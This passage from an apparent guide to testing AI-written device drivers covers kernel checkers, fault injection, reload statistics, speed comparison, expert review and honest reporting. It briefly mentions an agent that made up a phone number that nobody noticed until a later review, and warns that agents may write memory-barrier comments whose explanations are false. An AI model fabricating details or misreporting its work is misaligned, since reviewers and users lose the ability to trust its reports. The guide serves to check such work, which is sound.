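A second agent could write the tests from the specification. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) tried this on 41 programming problems, using faulty programs that had already passed the public sample tests. With up to 50 test inputs per problem, the agent's tests caught 95.2% of the faulty programs, compared with 80.9% for the best existing test generator. Those problems have a clear right answer for every input, so the results might be worse for a driver. The second agent should ideally use another company's model, since two sessions of the same model may misread the specification in the same way.

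### 5. Turn on the kernel's checkers and cause some failures

Many driver faults cause no visible harm during a test. Linux has optional checkers that report such faults as they happen, though they slow the kernel. FreeBSD has versions of several of them. For a driver that runs outside the kernel, such as the film scanner's, AddressSanitizer does much the same job as the first checker in this table.

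| Tool | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KASAN | Use of memory outside a buffer, or after the driver has freed it | Bad writes by the card itself |
| KCSAN | Two processors using the same data without proper coordination | Races it didn't sample, and some missing barriers |
| lockdep | Lock orders that could deadlock | Lock orders in code that never ran |
| Fault injection | Error handlers that crash or leave a mess | Most failures of the card itself |

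KASAN keeps one extra byte for every eight bytes of kernel memory, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Address Sanitizer (KASAN)*. In its main debugging mode, zero means code may use all eight bytes, and a number from 1 to 7 means it may use only that many. A negative number means it may use none of them, for example because the driver has freed them. The compiler adds a check of the extra byte before each memory access.

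For example, a buffer of 123 bytes fills 15 groups of eight and three bytes of the next group, so the extra byte KASAN keeps for that last group is 3. If the driver writes a 124th byte, KASAN reports it. Without KASAN, that byte might land in unused padding and cause no trouble until somebody changed the buffer's size.

KASAN can't detect a card writing to a freed buffer through DMA, one of the worst teardown faults, because its checks are in the kernel's own code. By default, it also reports only the first bad access. A tester who gets one report should fix that fault and rerun the test, or change the setting so that KASAN reports every bad access it detects.

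KCSAN looks for data races, in which two processors use the same data at the same time without proper coordination and at least one of them changes it. It briefly pauses a memory access and checks for another access to the same address. Because it checks only a sample of accesses, a clean run may have missed a race, and repeating the test helps. It also compares the value before and after the pause, so it can sometimes detect an unexpected write by the card.

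However, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Concurrency Sanitizer (KCSAN)* (2019) states that the tool can detect only some missing barriers. It would probably miss the one in the network-card example at the start, where the card reads a descriptor before the new address has reached memory, because KCSAN cannot observe the card's reads.

The third checker, lockdep, records the order in which code takes locks. Suppose the W40's transmit function takes lock A and then lock B, while its reset function takes B and then A. If they run at the same moment, each can end up holding the lock the other needs, and the driver hangs. The hang might happen once a year, but lockdep reports the problem as soon as both functions have run once, even if they ran hours apart on a single processor. Molnar and van de Ven, in *Runtime locking correctness validator*, describe this checking as a proof about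 every lock sequence that has occurred, provided that lockdep itself is correct, so the proof doesn't cover the reset function if it never ran.

#### Reaching the error handlers

All these checkers can only check code that runs, and error handlers rarely run on their own. The *Linux Kernel patch submission checklist* therefore includes exercising every code path with lockdep enabled and testing with at least two kinds of memory allocation failure.

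Linux can cause these failures on request. The Linux kernel documentation's *Fault injection capabilities infrastructure* includes a short script that loads and unloads a driver while some of its memory requests fail at random. Random failures tend to trigger the first few error handlers and miss the later ones, which have more to undo. If a driver makes 12 requests while starting and each has a 10% chance of failing, only about 3% of loads will get through the first 11 and fail at the last (0.9^11 × 0.1).

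A setting called `fail-nth` avoids this by making the first possible failure happen, then the second, and so on. The documentation's example tests a system call that creates a pair of connected sockets. The call fails in 15 places and succeeds on the 16th run, so 16 runs cover every failure of this kind. For network drivers, another option moves a packet's data to new memory at times when the driver might still use its old pointer. If it does, KASAN should catch it.

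None of the general options simulates a Wi-Fi card that stops responding. The kernel's checklist suggests adding specific faults for substantial new code. For the W40, the tester could change the function that reads registers so that it sometimes returns all ones, as reads from a removed card do. If the driver then loops forever, its error handling is faulty.

### 6. Repeat everything on real hardware

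The tester now needs the real card and an ordinary kernel, since the checkers change the timing. Each kind of repetition looks for a different mistake:

- Loading and unloading the driver finds memory that it never gives back and work that it fails to stop.
- Unplugging the card finds code that waits forever for an answer. Linux can also detach a card by software command, but the card still answers while the driver shuts down, so this is a much easier test.
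- Suspending the computer finds settings that the driver doesn't restore. On most laptops, a script can suspend the machine and set an alarm to wake it a minute later.
- Heavy traffic finds races and faults at the end of the descriptor ring. If a ring has 256 descriptors, the 24 packets in Varankin's network trace would never get to the end of it.

The most revealing tests combine these, for example by suspending the machine during a large download. Suspending the W40 laptop hundreds of times would be pointless, because step 3 already showed that the resume function is a stub.

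A tester who leaves lockdep on for a long series of reloads should watch its count of lock types. The limit is 8,191, and Molnar and van de Ven give 748 as the count on a modest system. If a driver adds 25 types each time it loads and Linux never removes them, lockdep will run out of space and stop working just before the 300th reload. It is best to check the count because Molnar and van de Ven's page is inconsistent about whether unloading a driver removes its lock types.

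#### What 300 clean reloads prove

Suppose a driver fails on 1% of reloads, at random. The chance of 300 clean reloads in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make such a run even less likely. So after 300 clean reloads, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%.

In general, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 appears because e^−3 is about 5%. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/*n*, and Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the matching figures of 300 and 460 clean trials for a 1% limit. Here is how long the test takes if each trial is a suspend and resume that lasts one minute:

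| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed (95% confidence) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 30 minutes |
| 1% | 300 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 3 weeks |

The same rule works for time. After 72 hours without a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate is 3/72 per hour, so the driver could still crash once a day on average. The real rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test hasn't shown that.

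If the driver fails on the 250th reload and the agent fixes it, the count goes back to zero. The fixed driver is a different program, and the fix may have broken something else.

#### When the arithmetic doesn't apply

The rule assumes that the tests resemble future use. Reloading a driver 300 times on an idle laptop reveals little about reloading it during a download. Tests can also differ from real use in ways nobody thought of. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, describes a developer who assured safety assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

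It also assumes that the tester notices every failure. A script that checks only whether the driver loaded would count a reload as clean even if the Wi-Fi then ran at a tenth of its normal speed. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

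Finally, each trial must have the same chance of failing, whatever happened before. Drivers often don't meet this condition. If the W40 driver leaks a little memory every minute and crashes after ten hours, 24 laptops running for three hours each will run for a total of 72 hours without a crash, but a single laptop left on for ten hours will fail. Ladkin thinks these conditions are close to impossible to establish for a whole operating system, because no two runs from start-up to shutdown get exactly the same inputs. For a driver, 3/*n* is best treated as the strongest claim a clean run could support.

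The tester tries all 13 of the W40 driver's untested operations. Nine work and four fail, so 27 of the driver's 40 operations work, or 68%.

### 7. Measure speed against a mature driver

A driver can be correct and still be slow. A fair test of speed compares it with a mature driver for the same card on the same machine. If the operating system has no such driver, the tester can boot the machine into another system that does, though some of the difference in speed may then come from the operating system.

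Wi-Fi speed changes from minute to minute as neighbours use their networks, so the tester should alternate between the two drivers several times. The tester should also record how busy the processor is. If both drivers download at 400 megabits a second, but one uses 8% of the processor and the other 60%, the second will drain the battery and slow other programs down.

The speed test should run on a kernel without the checkers, because KCSAN alone made one eight-processor system take five times as long to start. It should also cover many different operations, like the SQLite benchmark that revealed the C compiler's slowest query.

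### 8. Have an expert read the code

An expert who reads the code can find faults that tests are unlikely to trigger, such as a missing barrier that KCSAN can't detect, or a value that is right for the developer's card but wrong for others. The expert may also be the first person to read the code closely. According to *FeatureArc* (2026), agents wrote virtually all the committed code in 37% of 13,000 real coding sessions in one dataset.

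*SWE-Gate* (2026) measures how much ordinary tests can miss. It checks whether each patch fixes the problem, then whether it meets further requirements of the kind that reviewers set. Of 644 patches that fixed the problem, 221 (34%) failed the second check, although the models had received those requirements in advance. GPT-5.5 did slightly better, with 67 of its 227 patches failing. The second check covers only requirements clear enough to test automatically, so an expert reviewer might well find more problems.

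Reading a whole driver takes a long time, but the results of the earlier steps help the expert decide where to look. Before the expert starts reading, free tools such as Smatch can flag likely mistakes, including ignored error codes, though some of their warnings will be wrong. The expert can then start with the code that never ran in any test and move on to the teardown and error handling. The kernel's checklist also requires a comment on every memory barrier explaining why it is there. An agent can easily write such comments, so the expert has to check that each explanation is true.

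Expert reviewers can miss bugs too. Two people reviewed the line that later gave Torvalds a black screen, and it matched Intel's specification. This is a reason to test a driver as well as have experts read its code.

### What an honest report contains

The bare claim that a driver works leaves out most of what a reader needs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize benchmarks that report only a pass or a fail for the same reason. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, they argue that evaluators should study the record of what the agent did.

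An honest report should give the exact model, the agent program, the dates and the cost, including failed attempts. If each attempt cost $50 and the tenth produced the driver, the driver cost $500, and someone who tries the same job once will probably fail.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends recording when, why and how people step in. This help is easy to forget, and some of it matters more than the rest. Restarting a crashed laptop helps the agent much less than telling it which register is wrong. The log is worth publishing too, because later reviewers may find problems that were missed at first. The same paper describes an agent that made up a phone number, which nobody noticed until a later review.

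The report should name any existing code that the agent could read, since porting a driver is easier than writing one for an unknown chip. It should also separate what the maker tried from what somebody else has checked, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends. Finally, it should list known gaps.

A full report on the W40 driver could be this short: "Model M 3.1 wrote the driver between 2 and 20 November 2026. The work cost $410, including $150 for two failed ports. One person ran the hardware tests, corrected a firmware path and twice told the agent to continue. The agent could read the Linux driver for an older card. Of 40 operations, 27 work, four fail and nine are missing. The card does not work after the laptop wakes from sleep. Nobody has tried the driver on another laptop."

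The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* suggests that contributors state which tools they used, which parts of the code the tools affected and how they tested the result. They should summarise the prompts from long sessions. They must be able to explain and defend everything they submit, and should expect more scrutiny when a tool generated more of it.

### Judging a prototype fairly

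These steps can also make a good prototype look bad. Elangovan's Python code for AMD cards would do terribly on a list of everything a graphics driver should do, but he wrote it only to test the cards. The tester should judge the driver by the sentence from step 1. If the W40's maker claimed only that it could join a home network, the missing resume function doesn't make the claim false. The missing function is still worth listing, because a user needs to know about it.

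Judging current models by an old failure is just as misleading, because a newer model might do the job easily. The simplest way to find out is usually to try again.

### How much testing is enough

The right amount of testing depends on how much harm a failure would do. If a hobby scanner's driver runs outside the kernel, a fault will probably mean repeating a scan, so the first three steps and a few dozen scans in different modes are plenty.

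A Wi-Fi driver for the owner's own laptop needs more testing because it runs in the kernel. It would be reasonable to spend an evening running the checkers, leave the driver reloading repeatedly overnight, and keep a good backup. The owner can skip the speed comparison if web pages load quickly enough.

A driver that many people use needs more trials. Suppose a company has 1,000 laptops, and each wakes from sleep five times a day. A 1% failure rate would cause about 50 failures a day, so 300 clean trials are far too few. To be 95% confident that failures average no more than one a day, the company would need 15,000 clean trials. It could divide them among many laptops, provided that some also run for long periods without a restart.

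Before a file system holds the only copy of someone's data, it needs all eight steps, as well as crash tests and months of use on data that also exists elsewhere. During those months, the owner should regularly compare the files with the other copy.

Testing alone can't justify using a driver where a failure could kill someone. The strictest level in IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, allows fewer than one failure in 100 million hours. Ladkin calculates that showing this with 95% confidence takes 300 million hours without a failure, which is about 34,000 years on one machine. The same limit applies to software that people write. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA, long before coding agents existed, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.
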